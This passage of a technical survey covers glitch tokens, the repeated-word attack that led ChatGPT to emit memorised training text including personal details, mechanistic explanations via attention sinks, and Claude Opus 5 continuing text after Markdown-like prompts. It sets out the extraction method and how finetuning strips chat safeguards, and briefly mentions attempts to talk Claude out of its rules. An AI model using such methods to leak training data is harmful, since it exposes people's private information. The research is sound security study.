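The distance between the embeddings of two ordinary tokens is about 1.42, but between " SolidGoldMagikarp" and an ordinary token it is about 1.005. The glitch token is unusually close to nearly every token in the vocabulary, and about equally close to each. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed this when they found the same glitch tokens among the nearest neighbours of almost any word. Closeness to such a vector is therefore little evidence of similar meaning, which favours the first explanation. In GPT-2 XL, though, the glitch tokens are among the farthest from the average embedding (about 3.3, compared with a mean distance of 1.84), so the argument doesn't apply to every model.

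The differences between base models are also consistent with the answers being accidental. "Distribute" has no evident link to the name, and only code-davinci-002 and its descendants tended to give it as an answer. If a few training examples had taught GPT-3 models what the string meant, davinci would probably have given a related answer. Evasions also fit the first explanation. "I didn't hear you" is a fairly natural reply to a request to repeat a string that carries no information, and answers such as "You said 'string'" use a word from the request.

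Other replies preserve some of the original token's spelling or subject. Given the Chinese characters "龍喚士", which mean roughly "dragon caller", davinci-instruct-beta wrote " Dragonbound". When asked to repeat " Dragonbound", it answered "Deity" to all twelve phrasings of the request. For " Skydragon" it gave "Dragons" and "Spirits". It turned " InstoreAndOnline" into "Institute" and "Instruction", and " TPPStreamerBot" into "TPP practition", all of which keep the opening letters. A random vector contains no information about a token's spelling, so these tokens must have occurred in GPT-3's training often enough for their vectors to pick up a little about spelling or subject.

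ChatGPT's numbers may belong here as well. " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks" are usernames of r/counting members, and ChatGPT repeated the first as "182" and, for a time, the second as "406". If a little of that forum had survived in the training text, the names would have appeared next to numbers, but two cases could easily be a coincidence.

Both explanations can be right, for different tokens. A token that never occurred in training would have an arbitrary vector, and one that occurred a few dozen times would have a crude but meaningful one. Retraining GPT-3 from a new random start would distinguish the two cases, because replies that come from arbitrary vectors should change, while replies such as "Deity" should mostly stay the same. OpenAI never released the model's vectors, so outsiders could not measure whether " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies near "distribute".

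### Larger surveys

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic survey, *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. They gave seven chat models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, the repetition, spelling and length tests that Tang and colleagues later adopted, and found 7,895 glitch tokens in vocabularies that total 182,517 entries. Three of the researchers independently sorted the replies into five symptoms and largely agreed. The symptoms' shares on the repetition task for four of the models were as follows.

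| Model | Random characters | Repeats the question or its own preamble | Spelling mistake | Unrelated answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.2% | 24.4% | 12.8% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.2% | 16.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 15.5% | 0% |

Unrelated answers like "distribute", which made glitch tokens famous, were a small minority in every model. Random characters were the most common symptom, but Li and colleagues use this label for tokens made only of punctuation and other symbols. Such tokens make up 44% of the glitch tokens in GPT-3.5-turbo and 48% in GPT-4, but 5% in Llama 2 7B, whose glitch tokens more often contain accented or non-Latin letters. The shares therefore depend heavily on the model's vocabulary. For the length task, Li and colleagues counted all wrong numbers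 as unrelated answers, so by definition they make up 100% of the symptoms there.

Many of the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues found must have appeared often in training, including "hierarchy" for GPT-3.5-turbo, "Assuming" for text-davinci-003 and the common German verb form "wurden" for Llama 2. One of GPT-4's refusals was of an offensive word, which has more to do with safety training than with a missing vector. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens make up 2% to 3% of three finetuning datasets of instructions and conversations. Tokens that common are unlikely to be rare in pretraining.

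*AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) searched for tokens after which GPT-4 had low confidence in its next token, using only the probabilities available to paying customers. It found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies, about 0.5% of the vocabulary. That is within the 0.1% to 1% range that Land and Bartolo reported for undertrained tokens in open models.

The effect also appeared in newer models outside the OpenAI family. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) catalogues such tokens in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One person compiled it in about a day by telling the models to repeat each string and write nothing else. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised the results on his blog, picked out the token " Nameeee", which DeepSeek's models took sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. Such inconsistent answers suggest that the token's vector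 has little usable content.

The most recent and largest survey, by Tang and colleagues, applied the same three tests to every token in ten open models. Between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral 7B) of the vocabulary failed at least one test, and 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the length test. Models can get the length of even common words wrong, but Tang and colleagues point out that models count correctly for at least 80% of each vocabulary, so the failures are specific to particular tokens. Those tokens could be the long ones, which are harder to count.

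Without the length and spelling tests, the figures are lower but still well above Land and Bartolo's. Between 6.8% and 9.6% of each vocabulary still fails the repetition test, which requires a byte-for-byte match. Land and Bartolo's threshold of 1% probability is easier to meet, so a model could pass their test and fail this one.

Whether a model fails on a token depends on more than how rare the token was in training. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters have the same vocabulary and learned from much the same text, so each token was about equally common in both training runs. Yet the smaller model fails on 22,026 tokens and the larger on 15,878, so frequency alone cannot explain at least 6,148 of the smaller model's failures.

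### Feeding the same string as other tokens

A model can receive the string "rastructure" as one token or as several shorter ones that spell it. Tang and colleagues used this to repair glitch tokens without changing the model's weights or tokenizer. For each glitch token, their program, GlitchPatch, lists the sequences of normal tokens that produce exactly the same bytes. It ranks these sequences by how often their pieces cause errors in preliminary tests, tries the top eight in full prompts, and confirms the best of those on prompts not used to choose it. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the program replaces it with the chosen sequence.

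This repaired an average of 85.1% of the glitch tokens across the ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. A token counted as repaired only if it passed all three original tests. In one example, a model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which it read as a single glitch token. When the string was split into different tokens, the model correctly described an icon library. It had learned about the library but could not retrieve that knowledge from the single token.

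The 85% figure is weaker evidence of such knowledge than it appears, because repeating, spelling and counting require only the letters. A model can get those from familiar pieces even if the string is nonsense, as GPT-J did with the random letters and digits. The figure does show that the later layers can process these strings once they receive usable vectors.

Another test comes closer to measuring knowledge. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and asked questions about things whose names contain them. The share of answers that another language model judged relevant rose from 43.7% to 69.3% with the new tokens. This result also calls for caution, because the meaning of a name such as "ByPrimaryKey" is partly clear once it is split into words.

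How a glitch token is split affects how often the split repairs it. Undoing only the last merge repaired 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it, and splitting into single characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54%. Searching through alternative sequences does better, partly because it allows more attempts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the search repaired 85% of the tokens that had one to three alternative sequences and 99% of those with more than fifty. The 5% with no alternative, mostly single bytes and very short pieces, stayed broken. Other research has found that models often handle unusual token splits surprisingly well, which may help explain why these repairs work.

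Tang and colleagues also tested an older method, GlitchEdit, which leaves the tokens unchanged but replaces a glitch token's input vector with a blend of that vector and the vectors of up to ten normal neighbours. It repaired 58% of the glitch tokens on average. The rest of the network did not change, so for the repaired tokens the fault lay in the vector. In models that use the same table for input and output vectors, the edit also changes the token's output vector, so some of the gain may come from making the token easier for the model to produce.

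## Repeated words and the release of memorised text

When researchers asked ChatGPT to keep repeating the word "poem", it wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text, some of which matched its training data word for word. The token "poem" has well-trained vectors and any language model can copy it, so only the number of repetitions was unusual.

### The ChatGPT experiment

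In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much training text an outsider could recover from a model. They first prompted base models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. Depending on the model, between 0.03% and 1.4% of the output tokens belonged to long passages that also appear on the web.

With the same kind of prompt, only 0.02% of the output from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, was memorised text, measured across 50 million tokens. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. Either ChatGPT had memorised far less than the related model, or its later training kept the memorised text out of its replies.

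The researchers then asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word a few hundred times and then diverged. Much of the text that followed was nonsense, but some of it read like web pages, code or literature.

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training text, so Nasr and colleagues checked these passages against a substitute. They merged four public collections, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, into nine terabytes of text. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens of it appeared there exactly. To choose the threshold, they looked for accidental overlaps between the collections and news articles written after the collections were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they set the threshold at twice that length. They also excluded strings with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

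This method undercounts memorised text, because OpenAI's training text must include pages that the nine-terabyte collection lacks. The researchers measured the gap by searching Google by hand for 494 pieces of ChatGPT's output. They found 150 (30%) nearly verbatim on the web, but only 70 (14%) in their own collection.

With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The later, peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same sum. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. More than 93% of the passages appeared only once. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

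Memorised text appeared 150 times as often as it had with the Wikipedia snippets. That is an increase from 0.02% to about 3% of tokens, so the great majority of the text was still not a verbatim copy of anything in the collection. The snippet prompts were themselves an attempt at extraction, and Nasr and colleagues did not measure how often memorised text appears in ordinary conversations.

The word "company" led to over 164 times as much memorised text as "know", because words differed in how often they made the model diverge and in how often the text after the divergence was memorised. Words of two or more tokens never led to memorised text, because the model either kept repeating them or declined to continue.

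### What an ideal predictor would expect

Under Laplace's rule, a standard way of predicting from an unbroken run of successes, the predictor assumes that each repetition has the same unknown chance $p$ of happening, and that before the run starts every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of $n$ repetitions in a row is then

$$\int_0^1 p^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

and, after $n$ repetitions, the probability of $m$ more is

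$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 250 repetitions, the chance of another 250 is therefore 251/501, or about 50%. The chance that the next word breaks the run is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

This predictor never considers that the run might have no end. A simplicity prior does, because "repeat forever" is a very short rule. Suppose it gets a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, the weight of a 10-bit program, and Laplace's rule gets the rest. The forever rule gives the run a probability of 1, while Laplace's rule gives it $1/(n+1)$, so the posterior odds in favour of "forever" are

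$$\frac{2^{-10}}{1-2^{-10}}\,(n+1) = \frac{n+1}{1023}$$

| Repetitions so far | Probability of "repeat forever" | Chance that the next word breaks the run | Chance of 250 more repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1.8% | 21% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.3% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.0009% | 99.8% |

The prior weight of $2^{-10}$ is only an assumption, and another universal machine might give the rule $2^{-20}$. That would delay the point of even odds from about 1,000 repetitions to about a million. The conclusion would hardly change, because even Laplace's rule alone makes a break less likely with every repetition.

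Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct does the opposite. OpenAI let customers see this model's token probabilities, so Nasr and colleagues could directly measure the chance of one more repetition for 40 different words. At around 250 repetitions of a one-token word, that chance fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. The model therefore gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the repetition would stop, compared with 0.3% for the ideal predictor.

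Pretraining on human text teaches a model that repetitions end, but it can't easily explain such a sudden break. If the chance of a run reaching length $n$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it does under Laplace's rule, a run becomes more likely to continue the longer it gets. The training text would justify a near-certain break at 250 only if it contained many runs that end close to that length. Developers could conceivably create such a cut-off by removing very repetitive pages from the data.

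The longer words make this unlikely. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct kept the probability of repeating a word of two or three tokens above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. The arithmetic above counts words, so it gives the same answer however many tokens a word has. Human writers don't know where the token boundaries fall, and a filter for repetitive pages would catch runs of one-token and longer words alike. The difference between them therefore probably comes from how the network processes its input, which is a matter of inductive bias. A late divergence is evidence against the view that a simplicity prior governs the model's predictions on long runs, but it is weak evidence about ordinary prompts, which the network's training prepared it to handle.

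### Escape from assistant behaviour

Nasr and colleagues' first explanation is that a long repetition makes the chat model stop acting as an assistant, the role it learned in later training, and go back to continuing web text, much as a base model does when its prompt is nearly empty.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" gives good evidence that the memorised text comes from pretraining and that chat training hides it. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages recovered from ChatGPT, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and had two models complete them. Gpt-3.5-turbo reproduced the ending exactly in 3.5% of cases. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in 75%, even though the passages were not selected from its own output.

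In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues also removed the assistant behaviour without using repeated words. They finetuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 documents from the Pile, so that it learned to continue a text instead of replying to it. They then gave it snippets of Wikipedia, and 4.3% of the tokens it wrote belonged to memorised passages that were not among the 1,000 documents. When they finetuned it instead on 1,000 of the passages that ChatGPT had already released, the share rose to 16.9%. The share for the unmodified model was 0.08%.

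So ChatGPT has memorised a large amount of text that its chat training usually keeps it from producing. The explanation does not show why repeating a word should get past that training, or why repeating a two-token word should not. It also cannot account for divergence in base models, which have no assistant behaviour to escape from. All 12 open base models that Nasr and colleagues tested diverged, but at very different rates, such as 32.3% for OPT 1.3B, a model from Meta, and 85.3% for Pythia 1.4B.

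These base models almost never diverged into memorised text. Pythia did so in fewer than 0.05% of cases and the 65-billion-parameter Llama in fewer than 0.14%. So whatever makes a model stop repeating a word must be distinct from whatever makes it then produce memorised text. Nasr and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT produces memorised text because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times. They tested this on open models and recovered a larger share of the training set from those trained for more passes over it. OpenAI has not published how it trained ChatGPT, so whether it did this is a guess.

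### Attention to the first token

A second proposal, from Nasr and colleagues, is that a long run of one token leads the model to continue as though a new document had begun. In training, developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. The repeated token may have a similar effect.

Nasr and colleagues compared the attention queries of a repeated word with the query of the start-of-text marker in the 7-billion-parameter Llama. A query is a vector that an attention head computes for each position, and it helps determine how much information the head takes from that position and each earlier one. As the run of repeated words grew, their last-layer queries came to resemble the marker's query, which did not happen in ordinary text generated by the model. This is a correlation in a single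 model, and Nasr and colleagues say that model did not release any training text.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the resemblance to particular parts of the network. They started from the attention sink, the heavy weight that many attention heads put on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A head has to distribute all of its weight, and the first token seems to receive the weight that has no useful target.

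The network has to begin by detecting the first token. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that heads in the first layer tend to attend mostly to tokens different from the current one. Nothing precedes the first token, so there the heads can only attend to the token itself, and their output differs from the output at any later position. One neuron in the same layer perfectly separates the first token from later ones. Two neurons in the next layer respond to this difference by adding very large numbers to the first token's vector, and later layers attend heavily to that vector.

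The first layer does not really detect the first position. It detects a token with nothing different from itself in view, and a long enough run of one word comes close to producing that condition. Suppose that a prompt begins with $k$ other tokens, such as an instruction, and that each of them scores $s$ higher than a copy of the repeated word. After $n$ copies, the share of a head's attention that goes to the beginning of the prompt is

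$$\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s} + n}$$

If the beginning contains ten such tokens, each with a score advantage of 5 over a copy of the repeated word, it receives 97% of the attention after 50 copies, 60% after 1,000 and 13% after 10,000. These values are made up, but as long as scores have an upper limit, a fixed beginning's share of the attention must eventually shrink as the copies accumulate. The instruction to repeat the word is part of that beginning, so it loses influence too.

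Yona and colleagues prove that, in a whole transformer, the network's vector for the last copy converges as $n$ grows to the vector the word would have if it were the entire text. The theorem covers models that encode positions only in the queries and keys, as Llama and Mistral do with rotary embeddings. Because the theorem concerns an infinite run, they also tested finite ones. In Llama 2, the first layer's output for "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla" was already close to its limit after 500 copies.

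They then set the two neurons to zero, which greatly reduced the oversized vectors for both the first token and the repeated ones. They also edited one of these neurons so that it could no longer respond to any position after the first. In their examples, the edited model kept repeating the word, but they did not count how many divergences the edit prevents. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than 2 percentage points in all three models they edited.

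This account would explain the difference between one-token and multi-token words, though Yona and colleagues do not discuss it. When a two-token word is repeated, each token follows a different one, so the first layer's heads can usually attend to a different token. Yona and colleagues do show that two different tokens can activate the same neurons if one head handles both, so the neurons respond to the lack of a distinct token rather than to exact repetition.

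The state that a run of one repeated word leaves the model in may also explain some of the content it releases. ChatGPT often released whole poems and passages from novels when the word was "poem" or "book". If the model is left in nearly the state it would have after reading "poem" and nothing else, poems are a reasonable thing for it to write next. If the run had only reset the model to the start of a document, the choice of word should have made no difference.

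A model's response to repeated words should depend on how it encodes positions. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's input vector, so the copies of a repeated word are never quite identical. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 XL still gives its first token a large share of attention when every token in the text is the same, and that this attention sink moves when the position vectors are swapped. In models with rotary encoding, the attention weight on any single copy shrinks towards zero as the run grows. This is compatible with Yona's finding that each copy acts as a sink, since the attention is then divided among many sinks.

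OPT also learns a vector for each position, but OPT 1.3B still diverged in about a third of the runs. Base models may well break off a repetition for several reasons, including an unlucky random draw. A divergence shows only that the repetition ended, and the attention mechanism may cause some divergences but not others.

Yona and colleagues list further gaps. The number of repetitions needed to turn a word into a sink varied from 450 to 4,000 across four models. In Llama 2, some words, including "dust" and "another", never became sinks. The detailed behaviour of the first layer was specific to Llama 2. Most importantly, they do not know how attention sinks lead to memorised text. Their one example from a model with public training data comes from Pythia, which wrote a paragraph explaining how 3D printing works after 50 repetitions of "as". They matched it to a similar paragraph on a website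 in the Pile. The wording differs, so Pythia's paragraph would fail the 50-token test, and any model that knows about 3D printing could have written it.

### Uncertainty before memorised text

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that separates divergence into memorised text from divergence into nonsense. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 500 prompts, each asking it to repeat a different token. In 78% of cases the model stopped repeating, and in the other 22% it kept going. They recorded the entropy of the prediction at every token,

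$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

which is measured in bits. An entropy of $H$ bits is the uncertainty of a choice among $2^H$ equally likely tokens.

In one run, the model broke off and recited the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd". Its entropy was high for several tokens in a row just before the recital. When the model diverged into nonsense or continued, any rise in entropy was smaller or shorter. Ko and colleagues conclude that a sustained rise is necessary but not sufficient for memorised text to appear.

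The evidence from repetition is thin. In the main comparison, only one of the 500 repetition prompts (0.2%) led this model to output a verbatim passage of 50 tokens. The entropy averages come from other kinds of prompt. With prompts of random tokens, mean entropy was 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage and 6.10 bits over the first five tokens of outputs without one. These values are equivalent to choosing among about 100 and about 70 equally likely tokens. With a model finetuned to continue text, the gap was much larger, at 7.21 and 3.81 bits. The two groups of tokens also come from different positions in the output, and a model's uncertainty can change with position for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

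A better test is to raise the entropy deliberately. Ko and colleagues did this by using an algorithm to search for prompts that keep the model uncertain from token to token. On Llama 2 70B, 22.2% of these prompts led the model to reproduce a passage verbatim, compared with 10.8% of random-token prompts and 0.2% of repetition prompts. The gain over random tokens suggests that uncertainty contributes, although the search may have changed the prompts in other ways.

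The rise in entropy and the attention sink may be two signs of the same event. A model has the least context at the start of a document, and Liu and colleagues found that its default prediction has the most influence there. If a run of repeated words leaves the network in a state resembling the start of a text, it would therefore also raise entropy, because many openings are possible. A few of these openings lead into a passage the model has memorised, and from then on each token makes the next almost certain. This would fit ChatGPT's output, in which few passages came up twice. If the idea is right, Yona's edit to the sink neurons should also remove the rise in entropy before memorised text.

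### How newer models respond

The repeated-word prompt no longer works on ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about it in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing, and the 2025 version of their paper describes the flaw as patched. The prompt did not work on GPT-4 even before the patch. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs, but only 0.35% of the tokens it wrote after diverging were memorised, and these came from 23 documents.

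A model that resists repetition prompts has not necessarily memorised less. When Nasr and colleagues finetuned GPT-4 on passages that ChatGPT had released, memorised text rose from 0.6% to 11.4% of the tokens it generated. Ko and colleagues found no verbatim passages when they gave 500 repetition prompts to each of three chat versions of Llama. After they finetuned the same models on mismatched questions and answers and gave them prompts chosen for high entropy, between 2.8% and 6.0% of the outputs contained verbatim passages.

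The number of repetitions needed to create a sink has grown with each generation of Llama, from 450 in the first to 1,000 in the second and 4,000 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and only the last had been through instruction training. Even if the trend is real, enough repetitions would still create a sink, since Yona's theorem applies to all three.

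AVID (2026), a public database of flaws in AI systems, includes an automated scan of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. The model passed 254 of 256 trials in which it had to handle a string repeated many times. Its failure rate of 0.8% is close to the rate at which Gemini released memorised documents (23 in 3,750 runs, or 0.6%). AVID gives the counts without the outputs, so gpt-oss-20b's two failures could be leaks of training text or harmless breaks in a repetition. The model evidently resists this prompt far better than ChatGPT did in 2023, but 256 trials are too few to show that it never releases memorised text.

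## Empty and unfinished prompts

A long run of one word may leave a model in nearly the state it has at the start of a text. An experimenter can produce that state directly by giving the model no text, or only a few characters. The model's output then depends almost entirely on what it learned in training.

### What a sample without context measures

A base model given only the start-of-document marker should produce each opening as often as it occurs in the training documents. If the model has the lowest possible loss and is sampled at temperature 1 until it ends the document, the probability of any complete text equals that text's share of all documents in the training distribution. Many such samples therefore estimate the mix of document types in that distribution.

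The estimate reflects each kind of text's share of documents, not its share of tokens. If a training collection holds 900 forum posts of 100 tokens each and 100 books of 90,000 tokens each, the books contain 99% of the tokens, but 90% of the samples should be forum posts. Sampling settings can distort the estimate. Suppose 62% of documents are news, 30% are code and 8% are poems, and each kind opens with its own token. A program that samples from just enough of the most likely tokens to cover 90% of the probability would produce news 67% of the time, code 33% of the time and no poems.

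A chat model's output after the same marker also reflects its later training, which changed its weights. That training adds a marker that opens a user's turn, so a chat model can begin either a document or a conversation with no prior context.

### Questions written by chat models

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave the chat versions of Llama 3 only the opening of a user's turn. The models wrote plausible user questions, stopping when they produced an end marker, and then answered them. The researchers collected 4 million question-answer pairs, 3 million from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter one.

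The smaller model sorted the larger model's questions by type, and over half were requests for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and maths came next. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. The overall mix may be close to that of the instructions in Llama 3's later training, but nobody outside Meta can check because Meta has not released them.

The conversations were good enough to train other models. Xu and colleagues finetuned the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters on 300,000 of them. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the finetuned model won 25.1% of comparisons after a correction for length. The same base model won 14.6% after finetuning on 652,000 real conversations between people and GPT models, and Meta's own chat version won 22.9%. The score mainly measures the quality of the answers, which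 Llama 3 also wrote, so it is weak evidence that the questions resemble those of real users.

Developers often leave the user's words out of the loss in later training, so the model learns only to predict replies. Every position in the user's turn then has zero weight, like a context outside the support, and finetuning sets no target for what follows the opening marker. Xu and colleagues report that their method still produces high-quality questions from models trained this way. They suggest that the models have implicitly memorised the distribution of instructions. Pretraining could also be responsible, because web text contains many questions and finetuning on the replies may have been enough to link the marker with them. Xu and colleagues do not settle the cause.

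### What gpt-oss writes without a topic

The two gpt-oss models show the effects of later training more plainly. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) studied 16 models, including these two and others from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. They left out the conversation markers and gave the models 36 short prompts without a topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The larger gpt-oss model, also one of the 16, labelled all the texts by subject, and the main findings held with other labelling models.

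The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%. The two subjects together made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote the least technical text and the most literature (9.1%). DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with under 0.05% for gpt-oss. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to heavy use of exam data in its training.

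Ordinary web pages are not half maths and code, so gpt-oss cannot simply be sampling the beginnings of typical documents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as reasoning models for tasks that involve web search and running code. The blog post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes OpenAI's statement that, after pretraining, it trained them with reinforcement learning on their chains of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, much as it had trained its earlier model o3. One of the samples that Kwon and Zou print reads like such working. It includes a question about whether a problem comes from a computing olympiad, an alternative method and a draft implementation plan. OpenAI may also have chosen pretraining text rich in code and maths, and the samples alone are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

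Results from two Qwen models suggest that the mix of topics doesn't depend only on the last stage of training. The instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 presumably share a base model, and their topic distributions had a similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical. However, they may also share much of their later training. Kwon and Zou describe their models as reasoning, hybrid and standard instruct models, and comparing these with the corresponding base models would be more informative.

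The prompts were not perfectly neutral. One of the six styles imitates the start of step-by-step reasoning, with openings such as "Let's break this down", which makes a maths problem a likely continuation. Kwon and Zou found some variation between styles, but their main results held when they split the prompts at random. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which favours common subjects over rare ones.

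The samples measure how likely a model is to write about a subject when the prompt does not mention it, which is a poor guide to its ability in that subject. Fewer than 0.2% of gpt-oss texts concerned law, yet Kwon and Zou note that the model's scores on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse than those of other model families.

In 6.8% of the texts, the model fell into a loop, repeating a phrase that averaged 186 characters. More than 96% of these loops continued until the text reached its maximum length, which fits the earlier finding that models seldom stop repeating a string of several tokens. The phrases also carried traces of later training. About 27% of the loops from gpt-oss and Qwen contained polite formulas such as "let me know", though the models had been given no conversation.

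### Claude Opus 5 and three dashes

In those experiments, the researchers removed the conversation markers or cut them short. In July 2026, users found that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued their text even in an ordinary chat. Posts on X on 27 July showed replies that began with a colon or mid-clause, as though the model were finishing the user's message.

A 2026 post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, measured the effect. The blogger, a hobbyist, called the model 649 times through Amazon's cloud service and then 720 times through Anthropic's own interface. Most calls had no system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). In one set of 72 calls, the messages were little more than punctuation.

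| Message | Average length of reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| `----------` | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `1.`, `>` and others | 84 to 223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

The long replies were stories, essays, technical specifications and invented interviews. After `--`, the model correctly remarked that the message looked empty. The author concludes that the long replies are triggered by the syntax of Markdown, a text-formatting system in which `---` draws a dividing line and `##` opens a heading. This doesn't explain every result, because `>` opens a quotation and `1.` opens a list, and neither had an effect. The effect may depend on how often the characters open a document.

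The averages are rough. The 72 calls covered at least 15 messages, so each message got fewer than five replies on average, and the replies to ten identical calls with `---` ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. One reply of 5,000 tokens and three of 100 would average 1,325. The gap between `---` and `--` is probably real, since later experiments produced the same kinds of document, but the order within the upper half of the table may be chance.

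The author also tested whether a fault in the serving software was inserting stray text. The test message was the start of a file header, ending with the line "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id" or "_title", which turned the last word into "post_id" or "post_title", names for further lines of the header. Fixed text inserted by a fault would not depend on the exact characters sent, so the model must have been continuing the message. But it did not continue "The quick brown fo", and said in 12 of 12 trials that the message seemed to have been cut off. When a title inside a file header was cut off in mid-word, it wrote more of the file.

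### Why a system prompt stops it

Without a system prompt, the model responded to `---` with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials, depending on the settings. With a system prompt saying that it was an AI assistant chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in 0 of 24. Even if the true rate were 12%, 24 trials would produce no documents about one time in twenty, so the behavior may be rare rather than absent.

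A mixture like the one behind the human-text prior would behave in this way. The model has to weigh two readings of a prompt $x$, as a complete message or as the start of a document:

$$\frac{P(\text{document} \mid x)}{P(\text{message} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{document})}{P(x \mid \text{message})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{document})}{P(\text{message})}$$

Suppose the conversation markers make a message 20 times as probable as a document, but `---` is 50 times as likely to open a document as to be somebody's whole message. The odds are then 50 to 20 in favour of a document, a probability of 71%. A system prompt that makes a conversation 100 times more probable lowers this to 2.4%. By the same reasoning, a truncated sentence is more likely to be a message than a truncated file header is, because people often send half a sentence by accident but rarely send half a file header.

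These numbers are made up, and the account doesn't easily explain one result. The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." is a stock opening for conversations, so it should also have shifted the odds, but the model still wrote documents in 9 of 12 trials when it had that prompt and could not reason before replying. It wrote documents in 10 of 12 trials with reasoning but no system prompt, and in 1 of 12 with both.

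These cells are all small and come from a single author. Claude Opus 5 itself ran the experiments and drafted the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed it and led the author to drop two findings. Austin's Nerdy Things published every raw response and a list of withdrawn claims, so others can check the counts. But the samples from Anthropic's interface are incomplete. About 77 of those 720 calls ended in a refusal, mostly after unfinished documents, and the refusals hid text the model had already written.

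### Base model or assistant?

The prompt that spread most widely was "see the below" followed by a dash. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the prompt makes Claude act like a base model. Asking for "the story below" or "the math proof below" produced a story or a proof, which is how people prompted base models before ChatGPT. When the poster asked why it had written a text, Claude consistently replied that the text had come from the user.

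For *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), Luke Nicholls, who studies how chatbots affect people's beliefs, collected several hundred replies to the same prompt and variants of it. The replies ranged from single words to stories, poems and letters, and often began mid-sentence. Nicholls likewise compares the behaviour to a base model's, but adds that the model had not lost its assistant training.

Much of the text does look like the assistant's writing. Even when Claude wrote as a user, it used words readers recognise as its own, such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing". The most common theme in Nicholls's collection was delusions linked to AI, and others on LessWrong got conversations about mental illness, flattery and attempts to talk Claude out of its rules. One commenter thought these themes suggested that the text came from safety training.

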